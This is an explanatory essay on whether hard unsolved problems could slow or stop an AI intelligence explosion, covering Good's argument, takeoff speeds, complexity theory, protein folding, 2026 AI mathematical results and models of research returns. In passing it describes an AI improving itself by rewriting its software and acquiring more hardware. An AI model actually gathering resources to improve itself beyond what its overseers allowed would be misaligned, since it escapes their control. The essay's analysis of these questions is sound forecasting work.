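# Whether hard unsolved problems could stall an intelligence explosion

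## What an intelligence explosion is and how hard problems might stop it

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so strongly that progress keeps accelerating. AI that can do the work of AI researchers would build better AI, which would do that work even better, and human researchers would soon be unable to keep up. Some observers think this is close. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

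One objection is that the unsolved problems in science and engineering may be far harder than the solved ones, so that even vastly faster research would leave most of them unsolved. If the problems of building better AI are among them, the explosion might never start, or might soon die down.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

The classic argument for an explosion comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

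1. Suppose people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones again, and machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's definition guarantees only that the machine designs better than people do. He thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the fourth step also needs the unstated premise that a better designer can always make the next improvement. A research team ten times as capable as the last one still makes slower progress if its next problem is a hundred times as hard.

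The philosopher David Chalmers made the gap easier to see by writing the argument out as premises. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) distinguishes AI at human level, AI above the most intelligent human, and AI as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. The explosion happens between the second level and the third, and it requires that gains not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. Chalmers considers a case where they do, in which a 10% gain in intelligence makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, these gains compound to only about 21%, so there is no explosion even though every machine is smarter than its designer.

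So the dispute is about how large the gains from self-improvement are. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats these gains as returns on investment, meaning the extra thinking ability an AI gets by applying its current ability to improving itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Physicists use the letter k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. While k was below 1, the neutron count kept levelling off. When k reached 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until the operators shut the reactor down.

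Yudkowsky then describes three cases for AI. In the "fizzle", k is well below 1 because each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one copy. In the "combustion", k is just above 1, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In the intelligence explosion, k is far above 1, and an AI improves itself quickly by rewriting its own software and acquiring more hardware.

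The fizzle is the purest form of the hard-problems objection. Yudkowsky argues against it by pointing out that, in human evolution, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It gives some reason to doubt that minds must get exponentially harder to improve, but it is weak evidence about how hard it will be for engineers to build the next generation of AI.

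### The complexity brake

The best-known early version of the objection was a response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a transformation around 2045 that he calls the Singularity. Kurzweil relies on a "law of accelerating returns", under which information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. He calculates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005.

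In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued nearly the reverse in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review*. They allowed that a singularity might come one day, but denied that cheaper chips would bring it soon. It would also need new software, which they thought required a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. They argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress towards such understanding. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised the knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They also argued that breakthroughs in neuroscience, like those in nuclear fusion and cancer research, arrive irregularly and can't be scheduled.

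AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three routes to the software: understanding the brain, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves argue that none of them will succeed by 2045. The weakness in their argument, according to AI Impacts, is that they offer no measure of progress. Knowing that a field moves slowly and has far to go is not enough to predict whether it will succeed by a given date.

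Kurzweil (2011) replied within about a week. In *Kurzweil responds*, he complained that Allen had apparently not read the book he was attacking and had ignored its arguments. He also argued that the brain cannot be endlessly complicated, because the genome that specifies its design holds a limited amount of information.

Events have gone against Allen and Greaves's argument about brains. Developers built today's AI by training large neural networks on data, without a deep theory of human cognition. (Good had guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".) But this does not vindicate Kurzweil's reply either, since developers did not decode the brain to build these systems. Even if a problem is too hard to solve, progress may not depend on solving it.

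The claim that an intelligence explosion could slow because each advance makes the next one harder does not depend on brains. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount produced fewer than one. Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, made a similar argument from computational chemistry in 2014.

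A more recent version of this argument challenges *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI eventually makes AI research 100 or more times faster. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 newsletter essay, points out that AI products have changed from single models into systems with search, memory and the ability to run code. It argues that the more layers a system has, the less any one improvement changes the whole. In the comments, a reader who thinks an explosion is likely replied that *AI 2027* had already allowed for hard problems. The forecast assumed that unaided humans would need about five years to get from AI that writes code better than any person to AI that can do all of AI research. It is fast because it assumes that help from AI would shorten those five years.

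The essay is right to compare the difficulty of the next steps with the speed-up, because difficulty alone doesn't settle the question. It also predicted no obvious acceleration, which now looks wrong. Salvaggio reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. METR attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI, though a doubled pace is still far short of a hundredfold one.

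### Three outcomes that people confuse

The claim that hard problems will stop an intelligence explosion can mean at least three things, and an argument for one is often a poor argument for the others.

Many problems in science and engineering could remain unsolved while AI keeps improving. To train its next model, an AI company needs better algorithms, more chips and more data, but not working fusion power or a cure for cancer. Good's early papers blurred the distinction between improving AI and solving scientific problems in general. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) expected that after the explosion people would hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines, and Good (1962) expected "an explosive development in science". Evidence that most open problems would remain unsolved would be a good reply to those hopes, but it would not show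 that AI would stop improving.

The gap between progress in AI and progress elsewhere could even widen. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. They see a real possibility that only the narrow ones will accelerate.

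Alternatively, AI's own improvement could slow because the next steps become too hard. This is the outcome that contradicts Good directly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that his explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find, or if some other input, such as computing power for experiments, holds the process back. They also describe growth spurts, in which AI progress speeds itself up for a while and then fades. The timing of the slowdown would matter a great deal, because if progress faded only after AI had become a thousand times more capable, the world would already have changed.

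AI could also reach a ceiling, a level that further research could not raise, whereas in a slowdown more research would still bring some improvement. Chalmers accepts that physics must impose a ceiling somewhere, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near it. Any ceiling rules out infinite intelligence, which few people expect, but it would prevent an explosion only if it were close to the human level, and anyone who claims it is would have to give a reason.

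### Kinds of growth, singularity and takeoff speed

Growth is exponential when a quantity takes the same time to double at every stage. People often use the word to mean "very fast", which causes trouble in this debate. The table compares three imaginary AI systems that start at the same level and take two years to double for the first time. Each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before in one system, the same time in another, and half as long in the third.

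| Capability compared with the start | Slower than exponential | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 times | 6 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 8 times | 14 years | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 times | 30 years | 8 years | 3.75 years |
| 1,024 times | 2,046 years | 20 years | a day and a half short of 4 years |

The slower-than-exponential column uses straight-line growth as its example. The system gains the same absolute amount every year, so progress never stops, but a thousandfold improvement takes two millennia. The faster-than-exponential column follows an example that Chalmers quotes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by which time speed has doubled infinitely many times.

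That is a singularity in the mathematical sense, growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. In the loose sense, a singularity is any sudden and vast technological change. Kurzweil says he uses the word as a metaphor. "Intelligence explosion" also has a strict and a wider meaning. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and they use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as people or chips. Under the wider definition, acceleration that lasts long enough counts as an intelligence explosion.

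Exponential growth does not count as acceleration in this sense, because its percentage rate stays constant. It can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. He also warns against assuming that a curve will keep accelerating just because it has so far. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population and got an infinite number of people by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

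Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. Thorstad describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Chalmers claims only that takeoff would happen "within decades", although he thinks years would be a reasonable guess.

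Whether growth is exponential or faster than exponential does not determine how fast a takeoff is. Exponential growth that doubles every month produces a thousandfold gain in ten months. If the first doubling instead takes twenty years and each later doubling takes half as long as the last, growth is faster than exponential but takes almost forty years to produce the same gain. So a forecaster who doubts that growth will reach a mathematical singularity may still have to expect a very fast takeoff.

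### The order of the questions

Forecasters often begin with takeoff speed, since it is the figure everyone wants. It depends on the answers to several other questions, which are easier to take in this order:

1. In what sense are the remaining problems harder, and how much more research effort does each one need than the one before?
2. Given that, how many of them would a particular speed-up in research solve?
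3. For the problems that AI's own progress depends on, does each improvement add research ability faster than the next improvement gets harder? (Economists express this balance as a single number, the returns to research.)
4. What do the data suggest that number is?
5. Which steps of research take just as long however intelligent the researcher is?
6. Do the models fit what has happened when AI has attempted open problems?
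7. How long, then, would a takeoff last, and how far would it go before it slowed?

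## Deciding in what sense a problem is exponentially hard

"Exponentially hard" has at least three meanings in this debate, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

In computer science, a problem is exponentially hard if the work needed to solve it grows exponentially with the size of the instance, which is one particular case of the problem. If a planner checks every combination of a set of yes-or-no decisions, each extra decision makes a larger instance of the same problem and doubles the work. Ten decisions allow about a thousand combinations, and 300 allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

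People also call a series of different problems "exponentially hard" when each needs several times as much research as the one before. If the first takes one researcher-year, the second three and the third nine, the difficulty ratio is 3. This kind of hardness determines how many open problems faster research would solve.

Finally, the phrase can mean that each further unit of ability takes more resources than the last. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses chess as a model, because extra computing power improves a chess program less and less. Its author finds it "very plausible" that designing machines is similar, but admits that nobody can know. The author calculates that if a machine's rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows barely faster than linearly.

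A problem can be hard in one of these senses and easy in another. A programmer can write an exhaustive search in an afternoon, but running it may take longer than the age of the universe. A short theorem can take decades of research to prove and hardly any computing to check.

The usual complexity argument against an intelligence explosion starts with how a problem's difficulty grows with the size of its instances and draws a conclusion about the resources that capability requires. That inference needs its own justification.

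### What a thousandfold gain in computing buys

Computer scientists describe a method by how the number of steps it takes grows with the size of the instance, n. If the number grows as n², doubling the size of the instance quadruples it. If it grows as 2ⁿ, adding a single item doubles it. Suppose a computer can just manage an instance of size 100 in the time available. A computer a thousand times faster could manage a size of about 3,160 if the steps grow as n², but only about 110 if they grow as 2ⁿ.

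| How the cost grows | Largest instance before | Largest instance after |
|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 100,000 |
| n² | 100 | about 3,160 |
| n⁷ | 100 | about 268 |
| 2ⁿ | 100 | about 110 |

If computing power increases a thousandfold, the largest manageable problem becomes about 32 times bigger (the square root of 1,000) when the computation required grows like n². When it grows like 2ⁿ, the same increase adds only about ten items, because each item doubles the computation and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Another thousandfold increase would add another ten. The complexity argument is therefore strongest where the computation required grows like 2ⁿ and no better method exists, since a vastly more powerful AI would get only slightly further than people do.

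The label covers milder cases too. If each extra item adds 10% to the cost, growth is still exponential, but a thousandfold gain buys about 72 more items instead of ten. And n⁷ isn't exponential at all, although to someone waiting for the answer it can feel much the same. (Computer scientists call n², n⁷ and any other fixed power of n "polynomial".)

### Naam's argument from chemistry

Ramez Naam made the complexity argument in February 2014, in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, written partly in reply, quotes both at length.

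Naam starts from computational chemistry, which uses computers to predict how molecules behave. A dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing as it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet the work is still hard. He attributes this to the computing required, which rises much faster than the size of the molecule. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, he writes, it rises with the square of the size. He thinks creating minds is probably similar, so that a mind of intelligence 2 is more than twice as hard to create as one of intelligence 1. The difficulty might rise with the square of the intelligence, the cube, or exponentially. His examples of exponential problems are finding the shortest route through many cities, modelling quantum systems, and some cases of protein folding. From this he develops a model of successive AI generations in which self-improvement usually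 dies out.

The table shows why a trillionfold gain might disappoint a chemist. It would allow molecules a million times larger with an n² method, but only about 50 times larger with an n⁷ method. With a 2ⁿ method it would add about 40 items.

Chemistry, however, is a weaker example than Naam suggests. The computation needed to calculate exactly how a molecule's electrons behave does grow exponentially, but chemists seldom attempt an exact calculation. With CCSD(T), a standard method for accurate work, the computation grows roughly as n⁷. Chemists can reduce this further, according to the DePrince Research Group at Florida State University, by dividing a large molecule into fragments of constant size. The total computation then grows only in proportion to the number of fragments. This method often recovers nearly 100% of the energy that the full calculation gives for the interactions between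 electrons.

Naam's claim about the fastest methods was also out of date. According to the manual of Q-Chem, a chemistry program, researchers worked throughout the 1990s to eliminate n² steps. By 1996 chemists had a version of density functional theory, the field's main method, with computing time that grew linearly.

The usual shortcuts are still unreliable for certain enzymes, including the one that bacteria use to take nitrogen from the air, because the electrons around their metal atoms influence one another so strongly. An accurate energy is also only part of what a chemist wants to know about a molecule in water. But *Quantum Computing for Quantum Chemistry*, an essay about claims that only quantum computers can rescue the field, seems right to call talk of exponential barriers technically correct and mostly misleading, because the barriers apply to finding an exact answer, which chemists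 rarely need.

### Gwern's reply, premise by premise

Naam never spelled out how hard computations would keep AI weak, so Gwern fills in the steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to perform belong to the hard classes of complexity theory.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when the instances are small.
3. The best agent therefore solves instances only slightly larger than other agents do.
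4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all of this held, even AI well above the human level would change little. Gwern thinks every premise is questionable or false.

The hard classes mostly describe the worst case. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. But the conjecture concerns methods that give the exact answer on every instance. Satisfiability, the classic NP-hard problem, asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets every rule in a list. In the worst case, an instance with a million variables is hopeless. Yet Gwern cites a planning program that solved an instance with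 1.46 million variables and about 142 million rules. Instances from real planning tasks have a structure that a program can exploit.

Accepting an approximate answer also helps. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. They have found the exact shortest route for instances with up to 85,900 cities. Most of the difficulty can lie in eliminating the last fraction of a percent, which a delivery company may not need to do.

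Specialised methods exploit what people know about the input. A program that sorts items by comparing them in pairs needs about n log n steps, but if the items are whole numbers within a limited range, another method can sort them in about n steps. People can also change the problem. Engineers give a self-driving car laser sensors instead of waiting for it to see as well as a human driver, and warehouse owners paint lines on the floor to guide robots. Gwern's most telling example is codebreaking. Encryption rests on problems that mathematicians believe are hard, but the US National Security Agency often gets around it by intercepting computers in the post, exploiting software bugs or stealing keys.

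Gwern disputes the premise that the best agent is only slightly ahead, arguing that complexity theory ignores constant factors such as the quality of the code and the chips it runs on. These can make a program thousands of times faster, so Gwern concludes that an agent could handle instances several times larger. That follows if running time grows as n², and barely if it grows as n⁷, but not if it grows as 2ⁿ, because a thousandfold speedup then only raises the limit from 100 to 110. Gwern also suggests that an AI can acquire more hardware, but this too would raise the limit only slightly for exponential problems, and it doesn't apply to a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed.

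The stronger reply, about rewards, is that small advantages often decide large outcomes, especially in competition. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that Komodo, a leading program in 2016, would have scored 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which gives it about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Machines beat people at chess even though it is a hard problem with diminishing returns to computing, as the Princeton post describes.

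This doesn't quite settle whether hard problems could stall an intelligence explosion. A trader with a slight edge can take money from other traders, and a chess program needs only to beat its opponent. But an AI that improves itself needs absolute gains large enough to produce the next gain, and a small competitive advantage does not guarantee those. Gwern refutes the claim that complexity makes powerful AI unimportant, but leaves open how quickly AI would improve.

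### Protein structure prediction as a test

Protein folding, Naam's own example, is a fairer test than chess because it is a scientific problem with practical uses. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. In the 1990s, theorists proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in simplified models where the chain sits on a grid. A forecaster who went by complexity class might have expected the problem to remain unsolved for a very long time.

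In 2020, six years after Naam's posts, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in the field's main blind competition with accuracy close to that of laboratory measurement. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape using a neural network trained on well over 100,000 structures measured in laboratories. It compares the protein with related ones from other species instead of searching through the possible shapes. Its success doesn't refute the hardness proofs, which cover a much wider range of instances than it faces. Evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably, often within a second, so the worst cases rarely occur in living things. AlphaFold 2 relies on nearly every way around hardness on Gwern's list: ordinary instances instead of the worst, approximate answers, a specialised method and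 a changed problem.

The success has limits that matter to the hard-problems objection. AlphaFold 2 is much weaker on proteins with no fixed shape, and a static shape doesn't show how a protein moves or whether a drug will be safe. Its cleverer algorithm could replace an impossible computation only because decades of laboratory work had already measured the structures it was trained on. In 2014, the number of known structures and the quality of the methods were a better guide to what was holding the field back than the number of possible folds.

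### AI results of 2026 that moved the barriers

Gwern's list of escapes includes the possibility, which seemed remote at the time, that a supposed barrier rests on a false conjecture. In the second half of 2026, AI systems settled several conjectures that supported such barriers. One result confirmed a barrier to approximation, and others removed barriers that theorists had trusted for decades.

The confirmation was the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by OpenAI's model, in a paper released on 6 October. The conjecture concerns a network of points, each of which needs a label from a fixed list. Each link has a rule under which the label at one end determines the label at the other. If some labelling obeys all the rules, it is easy to find, because one can try each label for one point and follow the links. The problem becomes hard when a few rules have to be broken. *What the Machine Invented*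 (2026), a survey of OpenAI's results, gives the exact theorem, which implies that it is NP-hard to tell a network where at least 99% of the rules can hold from one where at most 1% can. The two 1% margins can be replaced by any others, however small, provided the list of labels is long enough.

Accepting an approximate solution does not always avoid the difficulty. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson explains that for a range of optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard technique called semidefinite programming is NP-hard. Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026) work out one such limit in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT*, for the problem of satisfying as many rules as possible when each rule has up to five variables. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 87.42% of the best achievable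 number on every instance.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every instance, which is a worst-case standard. A program could still come within a fraction of a percent of the best answer on the schedules or circuit designs that engineers actually have. But nobody can assume that a good approximation exists just because a problem doesn't require an exact answer.

The proof also illustrates the difference between the difficulty of a computation and the difficulty of proving a theorem about it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. An AI then found one, using what she called a "completely new bizarre code". The theorem is now proved, but the computations it describes are no easier than before.

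AI also refuted two other assumptions that month. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two of n points on a map, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Many theorists had assumed that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest paths. The underlying algorithm came from Anthropic's Claude. An employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it found the algorithm instead, in a session with no human input.

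Even without any overhead, the new exponent would save only about 1% of the steps on a list of a million numbers. It would not halve them until the list reached about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. There is also overhead from the hidden constants, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) soon simplified the argument, but with even smaller savings.

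The result matters more for its effect on problems related to these two. Theorists had spent years proving that if one problem was hard, dozens of others must be too. Many of these proofs also work in reverse, so a single new algorithm sped up a long list of problems at once. Other problems, such as checking whether any three points in a plane lie on a line, have no faster method yet, but one of the main reasons for thinking them hard is gone. A forecaster who counts such problems as independent obstacles will overestimate how many breakthroughs it takes to remove them.

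On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve satisfiability grows exponentially with the number of variables. Satisfiability had been the standard example of an exponentially hard problem, but its worst-case time turned out to grow more slowly than any exponential. If P ≠ NP, it still grows faster than every polynomial.

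The claimed refutations of ETH make no difference in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the rules of a satisfiability problem). No computer could store a larger input. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's version beats brute force only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. A problem can therefore lose the label "exponential" and remain just as intractable. The label can also overstate the difficulty, since engineers solved enormous instances of satisfiability during the decades when it was called exponential.

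Aaronson lists a larger improvement from the same OpenAI release, a method for multiplying matrices in about n^2.25 steps, down from roughly n^2.37. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, so a practical method of this kind would be valuable. But earlier record-holding methods were too slow to use on matrices of realistic size, and a lower exponent alone doesn't show that this one is practical.

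How hard a lattice problem is depends greatly on which instances are considered. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and one basic task is to find the grid point closest to a given position. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that in August 2026 an OpenAI model proved that even rough approximations to this are hard in the worst case. In November an Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm for problems on certain lattices with extra structure. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For example, when n is 1,000, the quasi-polynomial function n raised to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

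Cryptographers had hoped that lattice problems would resist quantum computers, and they favour structured lattices because these make encryption more efficient. The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in its initial assessment that the algorithm doesn't break the current US standards. But the group expects the attack to improve, so this theoretical advance may come to matter in practice.

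### Checks before calling an engineering problem exponentially hard

Someone who claims that a particular engineering problem is out of reach because it is exponentially hard should be able to answer these questions:

1. **What is growing, and how large does it need to be?** Exponential growth is no obstacle if the useful instances are small. A chemist who studies caffeine doesn't need a method that works for a million atoms.
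2. **Does the claim concern the worst case or the cases that arise?** Evolved proteins and real delivery routes are usually much easier than the instances in a hardness proof.
3. **How good does the answer have to be?** A route 0.05% longer than the best is fine. An encryption key with one wrong digit is useless.
4. **What supports the claim?** It may be a theorem, a theorem that assumes P ≠ NP, or only the fact that nobody has found a faster method. Theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years.
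5. **What does the best method cost at the size that matters?** The exponent alone can mislead in either direction, as 3SUM and satisfiability show.
6. **Can data, new equipment or a different design avoid the computation?** If so, the real limit may be how long it takes to collect the data or build the equipment.
7. **How much is a slightly better answer worth?** Where the value lies in beating a rival, a small gain can be enough. Where the next improvement depends on the size of this one, it may not be.

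Breaking well-designed encryption by computation alone comes closest to being exponentially hard. Encryption designers choose problems whose typical instances are hard, and an almost correct solution is useless to an attacker. The attacker may still find it easier to steal the key than to compute it.

Building better AI does much worse on these checks. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that it is NP-complete, and so NP-hard, to decide whether a network of three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples perfectly. Developers now train networks with billions of adjustable numbers. They adjust the numbers a little at a time until the network is good enough to use. They don't look for the perfect setting or need a method that works on every conceivable set of examples. The theorem has had almost no bearing on how fast AI has improved.

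Even so, finding better training methods may take more and more research. That would be a real obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but its size has to be measured in research effort and cannot be inferred from a problem's complexity class.

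## Calculating how many hard problems faster research would solve

Nobody knows how much research it will take to build an economical fusion reactor. It might take ten thousand researcher-years or ten million, so it is hard to say what faster research would achieve. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed simple models for problems of unknown difficulty in a July 2014 talk and a series of essays. Cotton-Barratt wanted to help people decide which research to fund, but the models also give an estimate of how many open problems a given speed-up would solve.

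### One problem of unknown difficulty

Each problem in these models has a difficulty, D, and researchers solve it once their total effort reaches D. In reality luck matters too, but Cotton-Barratt thinks including it wouldn't change the results much.

Someone who knows nothing about D has no more reason to place it between 10 and 100 researcher-years than between 1,000 and 10,000, so the natural starting point is to treat every order of magnitude as equally likely. Treating every researcher-year as equally likely is a strong claim. If D could be anything up to a million researcher-years, it would mean a 90% chance that D is above 100,000. Cotton-Barratt recommends the even spread over orders of magnitude as a rough approximation when no tenfold range has more than about a 30% chance of containing D.

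The range needs two ends, because infinitely many orders of magnitude can't all be equally likely. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x).

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose researchers have spent the equivalent of 50 years of research at today's rate on a problem without solving it. Their failure rules out every value of D below 50. Suppose also that D has a one in twelve chance of falling in each of the 12 orders of magnitude above 50.

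- **Ten more ordinary years** raise the total from 50 to 60, which is 1.2 times as much. The chance of success is log(1.2) ÷ log(10¹²), or about 0.7%.
- **Ten years at 1,000 times today's rate** add 10,000 years' worth of work. The total is then 10,050, about 201 times what it was, and the chance of success is about 19%.

If the fast decade also fails, D must be higher still. Fewer than ten orders of magnitude remain, so the chance that the next tenfold increase in effort succeeds rises from 8.3% to 10.3%. Failure raises this chance because the model assumes that the problem has a solution somewhere below the upper end of the range. But the chance that one more year of ordinary work succeeds has fallen more than 160-fold.

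Cotton-Barratt also describes a version in which D has no upper limit, which Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for the problem of building general-purpose AI. D follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high values. After z units of failed effort, the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/z, where a smaller α means a thicker tail. Every doubling of effort then has the same chance of success, however much has already failed. If α is 0.15, that chance is about 10%.

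Failure can also mean that researchers took the wrong approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who keeps thinking up approaches, some of which are flawed and will never work, without knowing whether the problem is easy or hard. The best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. As failures accumulate, the solver has more reason to think the problem is hard, and so less reason to blame any one approach for not having worked yet. This makes total effort a less reliable guide to progress, because a thousand AI researchers who all pursue the same flawed approach are no more likely to solve the problem than one.

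### From one problem to a whole field

The same arithmetic works for a field with many problems, but it gives the share of problems solved instead of the chance of solving one. Cotton-Barratt assumes that a field's problems cover several orders of magnitude of difficulty, with a similar number in each, and that hard problems are on average worth about as much as easy ones. Suppose ten problems need about 1 researcher-year each, ten need about 10, and ten need about 100. The three groups take about 10, 100 and 1,000 researcher-years in total, so each group takes ten times as much work as the one before for the same ten solutions.

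Cotton-Barratt calls this the law of logarithmic returns. Each doubling of total effort yields about the same number of further solutions. Like Moore's law, it is only a good first approximation.

Returns are roughly logarithmic whether researchers always pick the problem with the best ratio of benefit to effort or know nothing about the problems and divide their time equally. Cotton-Barratt tested equal division on a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under exactly logarithmic returns, the benefit of an extra unit of effort would fall by a factor of 2 between 1,000 and 2,000 units. In this test it fell by a factor of only 1.4, because few problems were left and each got more attention. With 200 problems, which cover more orders of magnitude of difficulty, the factor was 1.9.

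Suppose the field in the illustration has 100 open problems. A problem's difficulty is the total effort the field must reach before solving it, and these difficulties are spread evenly over the 12 orders of magnitude above the field's effort so far. Ten ordinary years would solve less than one problem on average. Ten years at a thousand times the ordinary rate would solve about 19, roughly 29 times as many, and leave about 81 open.

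The hard-problems objection is partly right. A thousandfold speed-up doesn't produce a thousand times as many solutions, and in this example it leaves four fifths of the problems unsolved. But solving a fifth of them in ten years would be extraordinary progress. If research effort had been growing at 2% a year and continued to do so, the cumulative total would take about 265 years to increase 201-fold.

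Another way to calculate the number of further problems solved is to divide the logarithm of the growth in total effort by the logarithm of the difficulty ratio. The ratio in the illustration is about 1.32. With a ratio of 1.05, researchers would solve about 109 problems in the fast decade, if the field had that many, and with a ratio of 10 they would solve two.

### The unknown upper end

The choice of 12 orders of magnitude was arbitrary, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the spread is only four orders of magnitude, so that the hardest problem needs 10,000 times the effort so far, the same fast decade solves about 58% of the problems.

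| Orders of magnitude above the effort so far | Solved in ten ordinary years | Solved in ten years at 1,000 times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | all, within five years |
| 4 | 2.0% | 58% |
| 8 | 1.0% | 29% |
| 12 | 0.7% | 19% |
| 24 | 0.3% | 10% |

Unless the field runs out of problems, the fast decade solves about 29 times as many as the ordinary one. That figure depends only on how much the total effort grows. The share left unsolved depends on how hard the hardest problems are, which nobody knows. Anyone who says that AI will solve "most" open problems, or "hardly any", is therefore assuming something about how hard those problems are.

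The upper end also depends on which problems are included. Everything scientists would like to know might include questions that need a particle accelerator the size of the solar system, while the improvements an AI company hopes to make in the next few years probably cover a much narrower range. This is one reason most scientific problems could stay open while AI keeps improving.

### The rate of research and the total

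Under logarithmic returns, the number of problems solved per year depends on the rate of work divided by the total effort so far. Research that goes a thousand times faster therefore produces discoveries a thousand times faster only at the very beginning, because the total also grows faster.

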